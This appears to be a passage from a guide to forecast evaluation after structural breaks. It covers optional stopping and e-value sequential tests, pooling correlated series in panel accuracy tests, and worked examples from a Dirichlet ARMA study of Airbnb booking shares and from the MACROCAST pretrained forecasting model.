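Forecasters who lack data often test again each time a new outturn arrives and stop once the result is significant. This raises the false rejection rate in the same way as trying several start dates. Testing at the 5% level after 12, 24, 36 and 48 months rejects a true null 12.6% of the time, and testing every month rejects it more often. Simulations in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) show that common 5% tests can reject a true null up to 15% of the time if the analyst may stop at any point. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) finds the same problem in the DM test and in Giacomini and White's test.

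Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, recommend e-values for this purpose. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so large values are evidence against the null.

For example, an analyst can bet each month on which forecast will be closer. The analyst's total starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 if the challenger is closer and by 0.5 if the benchmark is. If the challenger has at most a 50% chance of being closer each month, whatever the earlier results, the total cannot grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the analyst looks.

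Eight wins in a row give an e-value of 1.5⁸ = 25.6, so the analyst can reject after eight months. Ten wins and two losses give 14.4, which is too low to reject unless the e-value passed 20 in an earlier month. An e-value of 14.4 corresponds to a p-value of at most 1/14.4, or 7%, whereas a one-sided sign test planned for exactly 12 months would give 1.9%. Being able to stop at any time lowers the test's power. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* treats this loss as general, while *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* reports that sequential tests do not necessarily need larger samples to reach high power.

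Like the sign test, the bet ignores how large the misses are. A bet on the loss differential could make the total negative after one very large miss, because squared errors have no upper limit. Sequential tests are easier to apply to probability forecasts, because their usual score lies between 0 and 1. Overlapping forecasts are also a problem, because their outcomes are not independent. For a few planned checks of one-step forecasts, the 1.8% threshold is simpler.

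### Pooling series and regions

If there are too few forecasts after a break, forecasts of other series may add to the sample. A retailer may have only 24 months of sales since the break but 20 product lines, and a central bank can forecast inflation in several countries. The geometric mean of the relative RMSEs summarises the results across series but does not test whether the methods differ in accuracy.

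For a simple panel test, the analyst divides each series' loss differentials by its benchmark's MSE, so that volatile series do not dominate, and averages them across the N series in each period. The analyst then applies the MDM test to the n averages to test whether the methods are equally accurate overall. Correlation between series needs no separate correction because it already affects how much the averages vary over time.

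That correlation limits the gain. If each differential has variance σ² and any two series have differentials with correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The N series are therefore worth N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones:

| Series | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 123 | 123.0 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

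At ρ = 0.3, 20 series provide about as much information as 3 independent ones, and no number of series can provide more than 1/ρ, or 3.3, independent ones would. In the earlier example with 24 forecasts and a true relative RMSE of 0.90, pooling 20 such series raises the power from 13% to about 30%, while 20 independent series would raise it to 96%. After a break, ρ is often high because the same shock hits every series.

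Pooling also changes the hypothesis to equal accuracy on average across the series. A challenger that is better for ten series and worse by the same amount for the other ten has an average differential of zero, so the panel test will usually not reject it. If the break probably affected some series differently, the analyst should group the series before looking at the results.

### Twenty-eight forecasts from four regions

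*Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* pools regions during the pandemic. The data are the shares of Airbnb bookings that guests made less than a month ahead, one month ahead, and so on. One model ignores the break of March 2020, the second allows a sudden step, and the third allows a gradual shift. Each made seven one-month-ahead forecasts per region, for July 2020 to January 2021. The errors are distances between predicted and actual shares, measured on log ratios:

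| Region | No break | Sudden step | Gradual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.212 | 0.915 | 0.913 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1.203 | 0.934 | 0.931 |
| Latin America | 1.212 | 0.996 | 0.903 |
| Asia-Pacific | 1.207 | 0.884 | 0.937 |
| All 28 forecasts | 1.209 | 0.932 | 0.921 |

Allowing for the break reduces the error by more than 17% in every region, which is good evidence that it helped in those months. The ranking of the two break models is much less certain. The gradual model's overall lead is 1.2%, and it comes entirely from Latin America. Without that region, the step model has the lower error, 0.911 against 0.927. The step model also leads at three months ahead (20 forecasts) and six months ahead (8 forecasts). The paper reports no test of equal accuracy and describes the two models' accuracy as similar. If the regions' loss differentials had a correlation of 0.6,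 the 28 forecasts would carry about as much information as 10 independent ones.

The gradual model's advantage is clearer in its forecast intervals. Its 80% intervals contained 79.6% of outcomes, against 66.1% for the step model, and the gap was at least 11 percentage points in each region. But the ten shares in each forecast add up to one and all four regions went through the same pandemic, so this evidence is also weaker than it would be with 280 independent outcomes.

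The ranking of the break models is reversed in a second dataset, on the length of stays. Over 21 forecasts in three regions, the step model has an average error of 0.212 and the gradual model 0.247. The main analysis leaves out Asia-Pacific because the pandemic hardly changed stay lengths there. The gradual model was the most accurate in that region, so the exclusion worked against the model the paper proposes.

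### Majority-vote stars for 123 series

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, evaluate a small pretrained forecasting model against an autoregressive benchmark on 123 monthly US series, with about 300 forecasts per series from 1999 to 2024. They avoid the leakage that affects many pretrained models by training first on simulated data, then on simulations from models estimated only on the data available at each date.

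Their tables give the median RMSE ratio across series, with a star if more than half of the series have a one-sided MDM p-value below 0.10. One month ahead, MACROCAST has a median ratio of 0.971 and a lower RMSE than the benchmark for 86% of the series, and it is the only one of the five models with a star. No model has a star at horizons of three months or more, although MACROCAST has a lower RMSE than the benchmark for about 75% of the series at twelve months.

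Carriero and colleagues point out that the majority vote is not a joint test and does not control the chance of a false star across the series. The rule is still strict. If all the models are equally accurate and one common factor produces a correlation of 0.3 between the series' test statistics, more than half of a large group of series will have p-values below 0.10 only about 1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.6, the rate is about 5%. One of their tables covers five models, eight groups of series and five horizons, which again makes 200 cells. At a correlation of 0.3, we would expect about two false stars in that table, although the approximation is poor for small groups.

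The lack of significance stars at longer horizons is weak evidence against the model. If MACROCAST already uses all the information in the autoregression, detecting a ratio of 0.971 with 80% power takes about 310 forecasts, according to the earlier power formula adjusted for a one-sided 10% test. Detecting the median ratio at twelve months, 0.995, would take about 1,800, and more if the forecasts overlap. A panel test on the monthly averages would combine the 123 series and could detect smaller gains than the separate tests.

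The results support a small, widespread gain one month ahead across a quarter of a century, but they are less useful for choosing a method in a new regime. Carriero and colleagues plot the ratio over rolling twelve-month windows for five major series, and in each one the more accurate method changes repeatedly. For the federal funds rate, the model's ratio one month ahead is 0.863 over the whole period, significant at the 1% level, yet the model did much worse than the autoregression when the Federal Reserve raised rates in 2022 and 2023.
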